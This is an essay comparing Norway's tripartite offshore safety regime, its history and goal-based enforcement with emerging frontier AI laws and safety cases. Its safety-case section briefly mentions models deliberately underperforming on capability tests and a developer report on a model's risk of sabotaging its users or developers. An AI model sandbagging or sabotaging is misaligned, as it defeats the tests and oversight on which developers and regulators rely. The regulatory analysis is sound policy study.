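# Norway's three-party offshore safety model and the oversight of frontier AI labs

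## How Norway came to regulate offshore safety together with companies and unions

Since the late 1970s, Norway has managed safety in its offshore oil and gas industry through tripartite cooperation, meaning ongoing cooperation among a regulator, employers and unions. The state sets and enforces the rules, companies are responsible for safety on their own installations, and workers take part in safety decisions through unions and elected delegates. An expert interviewed in *Balancing trust and authority*, from the offshore safety regulator Havtil (the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority), called this cooperation perhaps the "most distinctively Norwegian part" of the safety regime.

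The model interests people who work on AI oversight because regulating offshore safety and regulating frontier AI seem to pose similar problems. Offshore, the companies knew far more about their technology than the state did, the technology changed faster than officials could rewrite detailed rules, and one failure could kill many people. *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, part of a Norwegian government white paper on health, safety and environment (HSE), defends the present system on much the same grounds, arguing that holding companies to account for their own follow-up suits an industry with great expertise and very rapid technical development.

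### The three parties

Havtil, an agency under the Ministry of Energy, develops the regulations, audits companies and investigates serious incidents. It can order a company to correct a breach, and it can halt an activity immediately if there is acute danger. The employers are the oil companies, the contractors who drill and do maintenance for them, and the associations that represent both. On each production licence, one company, the operator, runs the work on behalf of all the licence holders and must ensure that everyone there follows the rules. The companies have the main responsibility for safety because, as Havtil's *Safety and responsibility* explains, only they have the detailed knowledge, the power to decide and the resources.

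The third party is the workforce. Norwegian rules are based on the principle that people exposed to a risk must take part in decisions about it. On the platform, employees elect safety delegates from among themselves, and managers and employees sit together on a working environment committee. This bipartite cooperation stays inside the company. At national level, the unions meet employers and Havtil in two standing forums, one for the regulations and one for safety problems more generally.

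### A habit older than the oil industry

Norway already had this kind of cooperation on land. The main union confederation, LO, and the employers' federation signed a Basic Agreement in 1935 that set ground rules for bargaining and handling disputes, and its successors still apply. About half of Norwegian employees belong to a union. The sociologist and former minister Gudmund Hernes compared the resulting system to a Chinese box, with shop stewards and managers cooperating inside each firm, and unions, employers' organisations and the state cooperating in the layer outside it. Researchers have called the relationship a "conflict partnership" because each side accepts that some interests are shared and others are opposed. Norwegians also report high trust in one another and in institutions, which makes it easier for a regulator to leave decisions to companies and for companies to be open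 with a regulator.

The state also had experience attaching social duties to the use of natural resources. Hagen, Engen and colleagues (2025), in *Past Regulation Experiences vs. Contemporary Challenges in Resource-Based Industries and Technologies?*, cite a 1917 law on waterfalls and quarries that required licence holders to set aside money for construction workers and their families and to provide medical services. In their view, this hydropower tradition shaped the petroleum rules half a century later. They also argue that industries the state regulated broadly from the start have kept a closer relationship with society than fish farming or wind power, which it did not regulate that way. They present both claims as hypotheses for research, based on literature and four expert seminars.

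A research project summarised in the Norwegian government's *Follow-up of the HSE regime* found that three-party cooperation made offshore regulation more legitimate and more effective, but that structures that depend on trust are vulnerable.

### American habits and technical rules, 1966 to 1976

The first companies offshore brought a different work culture. Hadland (2018), in *Offshore safety in Norway to 1990*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes it as American in origin, hostile to unions and strict with the rank and file, and says people were ready to take chances. Managers to some extent saw safety measures as unnecessary costs.

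The government wrote safety requirements into the first licences in 1965. Drilling of the first exploration well began in 1966, and drilling regulations followed in 1967. Havtil's *Milestones for safety* slightly overstates the lack of rules when it says that the Ministry of Industry had no safety regulations in place when drilling began and assumed companies would follow recognised norms, which in practice meant American industrial standards. A commission began work on proper rules in May 1970 but did not deliver its proposals until June 1975. The government adopted most of them for fixed platforms in July 1976. These rules dealt almost entirely with technical matters.

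Parliament created the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate in 1972 to regulate both oil resources and safety. The directorate relied on detailed requirements and inspections. In 1976 it rejected the plan that Mobil and the state oil company Statoil had drawn up for the Statfjord B platform and called for the living quarters to be moved, in what became known as "the most expensive letter in Norwegian history". Havtil now says that under this approach companies did not take full responsibility for their own decisions and instead relied on the specific demands and orders that followed each inspection.

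It is hard to measure how dangerous the work was in those years because the injury statistics are poor. Havtil's *The legacy of Kielland* includes a partial list of accidents that adds up to 48 deaths off Norway from 1973 to 1978, 34 of them in helicopter crashes.

### Labour law goes offshore

The push to give offshore workers a say came from labour politics on land. In 1973 Trygve Bratteli's Labour government began work on what became the Working Environment Act. Earlier Norwegian law on workers' health and safety had relied on inspections and official orders. The new Act left employees and employers to solve problems at the workplace as far as possible, and its most important instrument was elected safety delegates. This account comes from the Petroleum Museum's *Working Environment Act*, which draws on the historians Marie Smith-Solbakken and Helge Ryggvik.

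The Act's extension to the North Sea was far from certain. The directorate and the Ministry of Industry both wanted offshore work exempted, above all from the limits on working hours, which the directorate thought impossible to apply there. In the summer of 1975, Phillips Petroleum, the American operator of the large Ekofisk field, rearranged the hours of its operations staff there, which removed the basis for the objection. The draft Act of August 1975 recommended extending the law offshore.

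On 1 November 1975 a riser, a pipe that carries oil or gas between seabed and platform, caught fire on Ekofisk Alpha. Three men died during the evacuation when a rescue capsule fell while it was being lowered. The Ministry of Industry immediately ordered Phillips to let its workforce elect safety delegates. In Havtil's *When the NCS became Norwegian* (the NCS is the Norwegian continental shelf), Petroleum Museum researcher Trude Meland recalls that the American executives found the order very strange and wondered whether an employee would really be allowed to halt production.

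Two weeks after the fire, the government appointed a committee under Kåre Halden, a senior official in the labour ministry, to decide which parts of the coming Act should apply at sea. Its membership shows that the three-party idea was still unfinished. Government agencies, LO, the national employers' federation and the shipowners had seats, but the offshore operators' committee and the union that organised most workers on Ekofisk did not. The union protested and gained a seat in February 1976. *Working Environment Act* records that Phillips stayed off the committee. That summer, the committee backed extending the Act offshore.

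A royal decree of 24 June 1977 applied the Act to fixed platforms, with some exceptions. Histories disagree on whether it took effect on 1 July or 24 July, and on how the industry reacted. Hadland describes great opposition and fears about cost and delay, while Meland says the law was accepted quickly and with little conflict on the fixed platforms. Both accounts can be true, since Norwegians already held key positions on the platforms by then, while American drilling contractors still dominated the mobile rigs. The rigs counted as ships and stayed under maritime labour law until 1992.

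### The Bravo blowout and internal control

In April 1977, two months before that decree, the crew of Ekofisk Bravo lost control of a well, and oil and gas poured into the North Sea. Nobody died. The commission of inquiry blamed the blowout on human error, which it traced to weak administrative systems, instructions and routines. A regulator that mainly inspects equipment can easily miss such weaknesses, because workers can lack clear instructions even when every valve is certified.

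Hadland traces the directorate's answer, internal control, to the blowout and the extension of the Working Environment Act. Under internal control, the company has a legal duty to check that it meets the safety requirements and to follow up what it finds, and the regulator examines how well the company does this. A royal decree of 1985 later defined the term as all the systematic actions a licence holder takes to ensure that it plans, organises, carries out and maintains its activity as the law requires. Before 1980, a majority of parliament's industry committee had already insisted that the authorities' control must not shift responsibility from the companies to the state.

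Havtil dates the first guidelines to 1979, while Hadland dates the official guidelines to 1981. The duty of internal control was older than the March 1980 disaster, which many accounts treat as its origin. The Office of the Auditor General (2021), which audits the government for parliament, found that regulations had required internal control for a few years before the disaster. The companies had made little progress with it.

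### The Alexander L. Kielland

The *Alexander L. Kielland* was a floating drilling rig used to house workers on the Ekofisk field. On 27 March 1980, in rough seas, one of its five legs broke off, and the rig capsized within 20 minutes. The disaster killed 123 of the 212 people aboard and remains Norway's worst industrial accident.

The next day, the government appointed a commission of inquiry whose experts included members from industry and the trade unions. In March 1981 the commission reported that a fatigue crack, which grows as metal flexes under repeated load, had broken a brace supporting the leg. The crack began where the builders had welded on a holder for a hydrophone, an underwater listening device. The weld was poor and the steel was low quality. Investigators found paint inside the cracks, which meant they dated from construction at the French shipyard. Experts appointed by a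 French court agreed that fatigue had broken the brace but thought a collision had probably started the crack. Four decades later, the Auditor General reviewed both explanations, found no evidence of a collision, and judged the Norwegian explanation better documented.

Many of the deaths had other causes. Doors and ventilation hatches stood open, and the water came in fast. Some of them could not be closed because hoses ran through them. Loose equipment slid across the deck and blocked exits. Only two of the seven lifeboats ended up in the water. According to *Working Environment Act*, just 76 of the 212 people aboard had received any safety training, and 50 of those had taken a one-day course.

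The record shows that the state's own oversight was poor, although inspectors had carried out every inspection the rules required. The commission and the French experts agreed that the last annual inspection, in the autumn of 1979, would probably not have revealed the cracks, because the regulations did not require the methods needed to find them and nobody regarded that part of the brace as a risk area. Safety rules were split among three bodies of law, covering the continental shelf, the working environment and shipping, and nine institutions shared responsibility for approval and supervision. The authorities knew before the accident that the rules fitted mobile rigs poorly and that the division of roles was unclear. They had also granted exemptions from the training requirements.

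The inquiry examined the companies much less thoroughly. The Office of the Auditor General found that the commission had not considered how the owner, Stavanger Drilling, and the operator, Phillips, had handled internal control on the rig. Police did not seize documents straight away, and several deck logs were never found. Companies with staff aboard were fined over missing safety training. None accepted the fines, and most of the cases were dismissed.

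Responsibility for the disaster is still disputed. A University of Stavanger study, reported in the BBC's *Rig disaster families 'failed by authorities'*, concluded in 2025 that a wish to protect the oil industry's reputation had overshadowed the need for truth and justice, although it found no deliberate cover-up. The Auditor General re-examined the case that year at parliament's request. Riksrevisjonen (2025), the resulting report, found no documents to support the study's conclusion about the industry's reputation. It held that the private companies bore the main responsibility, that the authorities' failings were serious, and that nobody can now establish how much those failings contributed.

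### One regulator

The sinking first changed the rules for rigs, which now all needed enough buoyancy to stay afloat after losing a support column. Everyone aboard had to have a survival suit, crews had to secure loose equipment so that it would stay in place if the rig tilted by up to 40 degrees, and exemptions from training became hard to get.

Reorganising the state took longer. The Petroleum Act of 1985 made the Petroleum Directorate the lead regulator for both fixed and floating installations, while most of the other agencies stepped back to giving technical advice when asked. The directorate inherited many overlapping and sometimes contradictory regulations, which it had reduced to 14 by 1992. Over the same years it gradually replaced detailed technical requirements with goal-based rules, which state the result a company must achieve and let the company choose how to achieve it.

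Until 2004 one directorate oversaw both oil resources and safety. In January of that year the government moved safety to a separate agency, the Petroleum Safety Authority. It later took on carbon storage, offshore wind and seabed minerals, and in 2024 it became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil). In July 2023, however, the government reduced the separation between safety and resource management by moving responsibility for offshore safety from the labour ministry to the energy ministry, which also awards production licences.

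### What the disaster caused and what it did not

Official accounts tend to treat the Kielland disaster as the main cause of the new approach. Havtil's *Turning point for safety work* says that a completely new safety regime followed from it, and the white paper singles it out as the cause of comprehensive changes in regulations and supervision. Meland is more careful. She dates the foundations, including internal control, the Working Environment Act and tripartite cooperation, to 1975 to 1982, and says that "much was under way or in place" before the rig capsized.

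The dates support her account. Elected delegates and joint committees came from a labour reform that began in 1973, and the proposal to extend that reform offshore was written more than two months before the Alpha fire. The fire added urgency and brought delegates to Ekofisk early. The Halden committee had already backed extending the Act before Bravo, so Bravo cannot explain the extension, though it did much to produce internal control. Kielland led to the single regulator, the stricter rules for floating rigs, the training and rescue requirements, and the pressure that turned internal control from a duty on paper into a working system. The move to goal-based rules has mixed origins. It sped up after 1985, but the labour law already contained the idea of leaving solutions to the workplace.

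Norway already had the unions, the agreements and the law before the offshore accidents, so it did not invent worker participation in response to a catastrophe. The accidents determined how fast and how far the state applied it at sea. The worst accident struck a mobile rig, the class of installation that the 1977 extension had left out. This is suggestive, but one accident is not enough to conclude that delegates would have prevented it. Meland cautions that, despite the many books on Norwegian oil, there are few studies of what the Working Environment Act did offshore.

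### The AI companies and the laws that bind them

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three laws matter most to them in December 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is much broader. It regulates many kinds of AI systems and applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It entered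 into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest of those duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

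## Rules that set goals and leave the method to the company

Norway's offshore safety rules have four levels. Acts of parliament impose broad duties, regulations state the results that companies must achieve, guidelines describe acceptable ways to achieve them, and industry standards supply most of the technical detail. Generally, only the acts and regulations are binding. The newest AI laws also leave the method to the company, but they have far fewer guidelines and industry standards to support them.

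### One requirement at four levels

The Petroleum Act requires companies to operate prudently and follow the regulations, while the Working Environment Act is the basis for the rules on working conditions. Havtil's regulations rank below these two acts. The Framework Regulations contain the basic principles, and separate regulations cover management, facility design and day-to-day activities.

Section 33 of the Facilities Regulations (published with its guideline in Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system*) requires every facility to have a shutdown system that can stop a dangerous situation from developing and limit the consequences of an accident. The system must work independently of other systems and go to a safe state if a fault could stop it from functioning. Workers must be able to trigger it by hand from strategically placed stations, and to make the facility safe from the control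 room without relying on any programmable part of the system. Valves must be able to cut off the flow of oil and gas and isolate the areas where a fire could spread, but the regulation does not fix their number or positions.

The guideline is more specific. It lists six kinds of valve that would normally count as emergency shutdown valves, and it advises designers to make conservative assumptions about leaks when they work out how large a fire could get. For much of the rest, it refers to two standards, ISO 13702 and NORSOK S-001. Experts from the Norwegian petroleum industry write the NORSOK safety standards, according to Standards Norway's *S Safety (SHE)*, and unions and safety representatives can read the ones cited in the petroleum regulations for free. The current edition of S-001, NORSOK's *Technical safety* (2020), is 164 pages long. The guideline refers designers to one part of it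 for manual shutdown and another for choosing which fires to plan for.

Numbers often appear only at the bottom level. Havtil's *§ 37 Fixed fire-fighting systems*, from the same regulations, requires a design that lets crews fight fires "quickly and efficiently at all times", but sets no limit in seconds or minutes. For test intervals, *Recommended guidelines for water-based firefighting systems* (2015), from the industry's employers' association, Offshore Norge, cites the 1999 edition of ISO 13702, which called for a function test at least every six months and a full-scale test at least once a year.

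A company that follows a recommended standard can normally assume that it has met the regulation. If it chooses another solution, Havtil's *§ 24 Use of recognised standards* requires it to be able to document that this solution also meets the regulation. Where a guideline uses the word "should", the company must document that its alternative matches the recommended solution in functionality and quality, but it does not have to show Havtil the documents beforehand. "Can" marks an option that Havtil already regards as equally good. For example, owners of some mobile rigs can follow a maritime standard for emergency shutdown instead of NORSOK. Companies should not combine parts of different standards unless they can document an equivalent level of safety, presumably because one part of a standard may depend on safeguards in another part.

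A nominally voluntary standard has considerable legal weight because it sets the level of safety against which Havtil judges any alternative, and the company must show that its alternative meets that level. Since the industry writes the standards, it also has a large say in what the law requires in practice. Havtil sits as an observer on some of the standards committees and assesses whether the standards are good enough.

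Some rules are still prescriptive. Norway sets a minimum number of evacuation routes on a platform and a maximum shift length, and a few environmental requirements make a particular standard binding so that every company does the same thing.

### Reducing risk further than the minimum

Section 11 of the Framework Regulations, published by Havtil as *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, requires companies to meet the specific rules and then reduce risk further "to the extent possible". A company must meet the minimum level regardless of cost, and it cannot use a risk calculation to excuse itself from a specific requirement. Above the minimum, it must choose the solutions that give the best results unless the costs are "significantly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk.

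The second test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose one could put a price on the risk that a safety measure removes. An ordinary analysis would reject the measure if it cost more than that price, but the Norwegian company may refuse it only if it costs much more. The regulation sets no ratio, and Havtil expects more for operations that could cause a major accident than for minor construction work.

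A company that does not know enough about how a solution will affect health, safety or the environment must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. Havtil calls this the precautionary principle. The guideline also defines risk as the consequences of an activity "with associated uncertainty", so a company cannot treat a hazard as small just because nobody has measured it.

### Consents, audits and orders

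An operator needs Havtil's consent before milestones such as drilling an exploration well, starting to use a facility, making major modifications or running a facility past its design life. The application must describe the company's management systems and risk analyses and include a statement from the employees' elected representatives. By consenting, Havtil expresses confidence that the company can carry out the activity safely and lawfully. It does not approve the equipment or procedures, on the reasoning that approval would shift responsibility from the company to the state. If the conditions behind the consent no longer hold, the company must correct this on its own initiative.

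Havtil then checks a sample of what companies do, choosing its targets by risk rather than on a fixed timetable. It usually announces an audit well ahead and meets managers and employees before going offshore. On the facility, it meets the safety delegates separately so that they can speak for the workforce. Many audits examine the management system behind a company's internal control, while in others inspectors check physical conditions on site. Havtil publishes its audit reports. It investigates serious incidents mainly to find the causes and leaves possible crimes to the police.

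When Havtil finds a breach, it first asks how the company will deal with it. For serious breaches, it can issue an order, normally after giving notice. It can also halt work, back an order with a coercive fine, or impose an administrative fine for serious and repeated breaches of the working environment rules.

A recent case shows how Havtil enforces a rule that contains no number. ConocoPhillips told the regulator in 2023 and 2024 that response times for fire water did not meet the rules on seven facilities on the Ekofisk and Eldfisk fields. It later said that it had no specific plans for further corrections and had not decided whether to apply for an exemption. The company had tested its systems one at a time, so it did not know how quickly water would come if all the systems serving an area started together. Havtil's *Order to ConocoPhillips Ekofisk and Eldfisk response time for fire water*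 required the company to make firefighting quick and effective on all its facilities and to submit a binding plan by 12 March 2026. Even in a formal order, Havtil let the company choose the method and, at first, set the completion date in its plan.

Prescriptive rules do not guarantee compliance either. In April 2025 Equinor, the state-controlled company formerly called Statoil, asked for an exemption to do planned engine maintenance at night on the Troll A platform. Havtil refused and Equinor did not appeal. In July Equinor used night work anyway, to repair a leak that workers had found during the maintenance. Havtil rejected the idea that the repair was a separate matter and issued an order that October (*Order to Equinor Troll A use of night work*, 2025).

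### The Auditor General's criticism

The effectiveness of this supervision became a political question after oil prices fell in 2014. Companies cut costs, cooperation with the unions suffered, and the unions were among those who called for an audit of the regulator, Havtil. The Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined Havtil's work, mainly from 2013 to 2017, by reviewing its general practice and studying four cases closely: the Goliat platform, an incident on the drilling rig *Songa Endurance*, and the onshore plants at Nyhamna and Mongstad. It found that supervision in these cases had only a limited effect on how companies looked after safety.

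Goliat, operated by the Italian company Eni, was the worst example. Havtil had repeatedly recorded problems there since 2012, including poor control of ignition sources, such as electrical faults that could ignite escaping gas. It still consented to the start of operations in January 2016, on condition that Eni and its partner Equinor could document that they had met certain requirements. Apart from one meeting, Havtil did not ask for the documentation. Equinor's own review, which came out after the consent, found great uncertainty about how much work remained, but Havtil did not request a copy. Eni claimed to have corrected serious breaches when it had not. Havtil did not order production to stop until autumn 2017, following a report of concern about the electrical system.

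Havtil knew of repeated gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog at Mongstad. Its 2016 maintenance audit there examined the management system but not the physical condition of the plant. A serious gas leak followed later that year, and breaches of the regulations contributed directly to it. Equinor had known more about the problems than it told the auditors.

The *Songa Endurance* case concerned whether Equinor had learned from earlier incidents. Five serious incidents at its operations between 2004 and 2016 had many of the same underlying causes. After incidents in 2010, 2012 and 2016, Havtil ordered the company to work out why its earlier measures had failed. The Auditor General concluded that Havtil had not followed up well enough to make sure the company learned the lessons.

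Havtil rarely went beyond orders. It halted operations once in the period under review, and up to that time it had never used coercive fines or financial penalties for breaches. The Auditor General accepted that orders can work well when a company takes its duties seriously. But Havtil relied too heavily on meetings and written assurances, and some of the assurances were false. The review was more positive about how Havtil generally handled incidents and reports of concern.

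The labour minister replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent the industry. That is a fair objection to using them to estimate how often supervision fails. But the auditors had chosen facilities that needed special attention, and Havtil had followed them more closely than usual, so it is difficult to dismiss the failures as inattention.

Anne Myhrvold, Havtil's director general, replied in the regulator's *Honestly speaking* that she too thought the cases were not necessarily representative, but that Havtil would not spend energy arguing about them. It had begun to demand better documentation that companies had corrected breaches, verify the corrections itself where necessary, and use its powers more deliberately. Myhrvold still defended dialogue, saying it can often get a breach corrected faster than a formal order. She denied that trusting companies was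 naive and warned that the model would collapse if the regulator could not rely on them. Havtil thus kept trust as the basis of the system but promised to check more often whether companies deserved it. The recent orders to ConocoPhillips and Equinor are consistent with that promise, though two cases cannot show how much Havtil's practice has changed.

### What flexible rules demand

A US National Academies committee studied rules of this kind in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). It sorted rules by whether they prescribe a means or an end, and by whether they address one part of a danger ("micro") or the whole of it ("macro"). The table adapts examples from the study and from Coglianese's *NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*.

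| | One part of the danger (micro) | The whole danger (macro) |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Prescriptive: build a set number of evacuation routes | Management-based: analyse risks and run a safety management programme |
| **Ends** | Performance-based: people must be able to leave a building within a set time | General duty: avoid an accident |

The committee placed Norway's regime mainly in the management-based group, although people usually call it goal-setting or performance-based. An operator complies if it analyses its risks rigorously, plans how to manage them and carries out the plan, so an accident does not in itself prove a breach. This classification is consistent with Norway's own description of its rules, because requirements such as those on shutdown and firefighting each state a result for one part of the danger, while the company has to follow a process for the danger as a whole.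 The standards beneath these rules add a lot of prescriptive detail.

Flexible rules suit dangers that arise from how a particular facility works, and they keep up better with new technology. But they require a regulator that can judge unfamiliar solutions. At the time of the study, Norway's regulator had about 170 staff for some 60 mobile drilling units and 80 production platforms. A former official told the committee that the agency had to retrain people and hire many technical experts when it gave up detailed rules. Keeping such experts is hard when the industry pays much more.

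Union officials recalled that offshore employees, used to clear requirements, also worried that operators would set priorities and write plans that nobody on the platform could evaluate. A worker can count evacuation routes but cannot easily check a risk analysis. This is part of the case for involving unions offshore, because with fewer fixed rules, employees have less to appeal to unless they have a say in the company's choices.

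The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* says that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of different rule types are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on what works under which conditions is lacking. It advises matching the type of rule to the problem, the companies and the regulator's capacity, and often combining types. The Goliat case supports the warning about capacity. It also shows a regulator whose expertise did little good, because Havtil did not go and check what it had reason to doubt.

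### AI on the platform

The use of AI in the oil industry is a good test of goal-setting rules, because the technology is new and has few good standards. Havtil made AI its main issue for 2025. In a letter to the companies, it said its rules already apply to AI because they state functions to fulfil and do not depend on a particular technology. It went through the regulations section by section to show how.

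Some of the resulting requirements are specific. A shutdown or fire detection system that includes AI must still be independent wherever the rules already require it. Tests of an AI system must cover faults and accident situations as well as normal operation. Companies must document the system, possibly including its training data, and make the documentation available for audits. They must involve users and employee representatives in developing and introducing AI that affects safety or the working environment. Maintenance now includes checking the model for bias and failures throughout its lifetime.

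Other requirements are much harder to apply. Decisions informed by AI must have "the requisite quality", and analyses must use recognised models that suit their purpose. Inspectors need an accepted way to measure quality before they can enforce this. Havtil admitted in the same letter that there is little knowledge to guide decisions about AI in safety-related systems, that the technology is often not reliable or documented well enough, and that little is known about how AI might contribute to incidents. It concluded that the precautionary principle must apply. During audits, it had often met decision-makers who knew little about how the rules covered AI.

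Havtil had also commissioned a study from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies and advises industry. DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries* reports the study's conclusion that the existing regulations are sufficient if companies apply them correctly, but that the industry needs common guidelines on AI. More than 15 DNV experts contributed to the study, which reviewed over 100 publications and expert opinion but did not test the rules on working systems. DNV has an interest in the recommendation because it develops guidelines and standards for the industry, although Havtil identified the same gap in its own letter.

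Goal-based rules gave Havtil a legal basis for supervising AI without waiting for new legislation, which detailed rules could not have done. They work best where an older requirement settles the matter. Section 33, for example, already requires a way to make the facility safe without using any programmable part of the shutdown system, so no AI model can take over that function, however well it performs. Where the goal is vague, companies and inspectors have to work out what it means with little help from standards.

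### AI laws of the same kind

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of regulating frontier AI. Regulators can set high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, or specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting with principles, while regulators closely oversee how developers apply them and urgently build their own expertise. As knowledge grows, the requirements should probably become more specific.

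That recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The third assumption is the most open to challenge, because developers may know their models best and still have commercial reasons to choose weak safeguards. The paper therefore pairs principles with close oversight. Norway moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards goals. It could remove technical detail from its regulations partly because industry standards could provide it instead, whereas AI legislators have started with goals before such standards exist.

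California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The Act defines catastrophic risk roughly as a material contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by publishing a lenient threshold and keeping to it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act is built on the same duty and adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

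Norwegian operators also set some of their own criteria for acceptable risk. But they must meet specific regulations for particular dangers, whatever the cost, and then reduce risk further until the expense becomes clearly disproportionate. SB 53 is a management-based law like Norway's, in the National Academies' terms, but it has no equivalent of either requirement.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter define in advance what level of risk they will accept, commit not to go ahead with a model that fails their criteria, and give the Commission a report on each model. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove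 it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers come close to Havtil's, but neither the EU nor the two American states require anything like a Norwegian consent before a company releases a frontier model.

### Where the levels are empty

The EU's duty to test models makes the best comparison with the shutdown rule, because it has the most beneath it.

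| Level | Emergency shutdown in Norway | Testing a model with systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Operate prudently and follow the regulations | Evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing |
| Regulation | Section 33: an independent system that can stop accidents developing | No separate rules on test methods when the Code appeared |
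| Guideline | Which valves to include, what leaks to assume, which standards to use | The Code: kinds of test, scientific rigour, outside evaluators |
| Industry standard | NORSOK S-001 and ISO 13702 | No official European standard for these models when the Code appeared |

The AI Act and the Code cover the act and guideline levels well. The Code describes suitable methods, including benchmarks, attempts by testers to make a model misbehave ("red-teaming"), and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. It calls for reproducible tests that draw out the model's full abilities, normally with independent evaluators taking part. The gap at the regulation level matters less than it seems because the AI Act applies directly and is quite detailed.

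The lack of an agreed standard is a more serious problem. The Act refers to "standardised protocols", but few agreed protocols exist for the most severe risks, so the Code relies on the state of the art, which the developers largely define. General standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage AI, do not specify how many experts should try to extract dangerous biological advice from a model, how long they should spend, or what result should stop its release. An offshore inspector can compare an unusual shutdown design with 164 pages of agreed practice, while an official assessing an unusual model test has mainly the Code's general criteria and other companies' reports.

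The EU nevertheless follows the same logic as Norway's rule on departures, intentionally or not. A provider can rely on the Code to show compliance until an official standard appears, and one that does not follow it must show that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, so it has to make that case itself. California provides even less detail at the lower levels. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but does not name any that it must use.

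### Safety cases and outside auditors

Where there is no standard, a regulator can require the company to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law requires one for every offshore installation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the model will behave well even though it is able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

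The argument from inability is the simplest. A developer would identify how a model could contribute to a disaster, work out which abilities each route would need, and show by testing that the model lacks them. The argument is weakest where it infers inability from a failed test, because the testers may have used poor methods or the model may have underperformed deliberately. As models become more capable, this argument fails and the developer has to rely on the other arguments, which have less mature evidence.

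Companies have begun to use the method. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for a review of the safety case when a model reaches certain dangerous levels of capability. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report that used several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging its users or developers was very low but not negligible. The EU Code similarly requires a company to explain in its report why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. As Goliat showed, a written argument can be persuasive but wrong, so somebody has to check it against the facts.

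SB 53 requires companies to describe their use of outside assessors but not to undergo an independent audit. A 2026 California bill on independent auditing addresses that gap. Experience in American offshore regulation suggests that the choice of auditor will matter a great deal. According to the National Academies, the US regulator found that operators who audited their own safety programmes cared more about the paperwork than about putting the programmes into practice. The regulator therefore required outside audits, but it lacked the capacity to accredit the auditors and handed that task to a centre run by the oil industry's own trade association.

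## Elected safety delegates and their right to stop dangerous work

When rules only set goals, workers need a say in how the company meets them, as Havtil also argues. Chapters 6 and 7 of the Working Environment Act give workers that say through elected safety delegates and joint committees. The Act also lets a delegate stop dangerous work without asking a manager.

### What a delegate does

Norwegian companies with five or more employees must have a safety delegate. Before January 2024, the threshold was ten. Colleagues elect the delegate, normally for two years. Each delegate looks after a defined area, which must be small enough for one person to keep track of. Where people work shifts, each shift should generally have a delegate. A company with several delegates must also have a senior delegate to coordinate them.

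The employer pays for safety delegates' training and work. Training normally takes at least 40 hours, and delegates can take it on courses run by the unions. They do the job mainly during working hours, get whatever time they need for it, and must not lose income because of it.

The employer must tell delegates about work-related illnesses, accidents, near misses and technical faults in their area, and show them reports and measurements that concern health at work. It must also consult them while planning any change that matters for the working environment. Arbeidstilsynet, the Labour Inspection Authority, supervises workplaces on land. Its *Regulations concerning organisation management and employee participation* likewise require companies to consult the delegate while they are still preparing safety procedures and emergency plans for diving. Havtil's Framework Regulations extend participation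 to every phase of the petroleum industry's work, so it should begin well before a platform starts producing.

A delegate who discovers a hazard first warns the workers nearby. If that does not remove the danger, the delegate tells the employer, who must reply. If the employer does nothing within a reasonable time, the delegate takes the matter to the joint committee or the regulator. Being consulted does not give the delegate a veto. Arbeidstilsynet's *Safety Representative* describes the delegate as an intermediary between employees and employer who helps with preventive work.

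### The working environment committee

Companies with at least 30 employees must have a working environment committee, and those with between 10 and 30 must set one up if either the employer or the employees ask for it. The two sides have equal numbers of seats and take turns choosing the chair, who breaks ties. The company's health service attends but does not vote.

The committee discusses plans that could significantly affect the working environment, such as new machinery, building work and working-hour arrangements. It also reviews reports of accidents and near misses to find out why they happened.

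Under the Working Environment Act, the working environment committee can order the employer to take a specific measure by a set date if it thinks this is necessary to protect life or health. It can also order measurements to find out whether a hazard exists, or appoint specialists to investigate an accident. An employer who cannot carry out an order must refer it to the regulator without delay. In companies too small to have a committee, the ministry can give the safety delegate most of the committee's tasks, but not the power to order measures or investigations.

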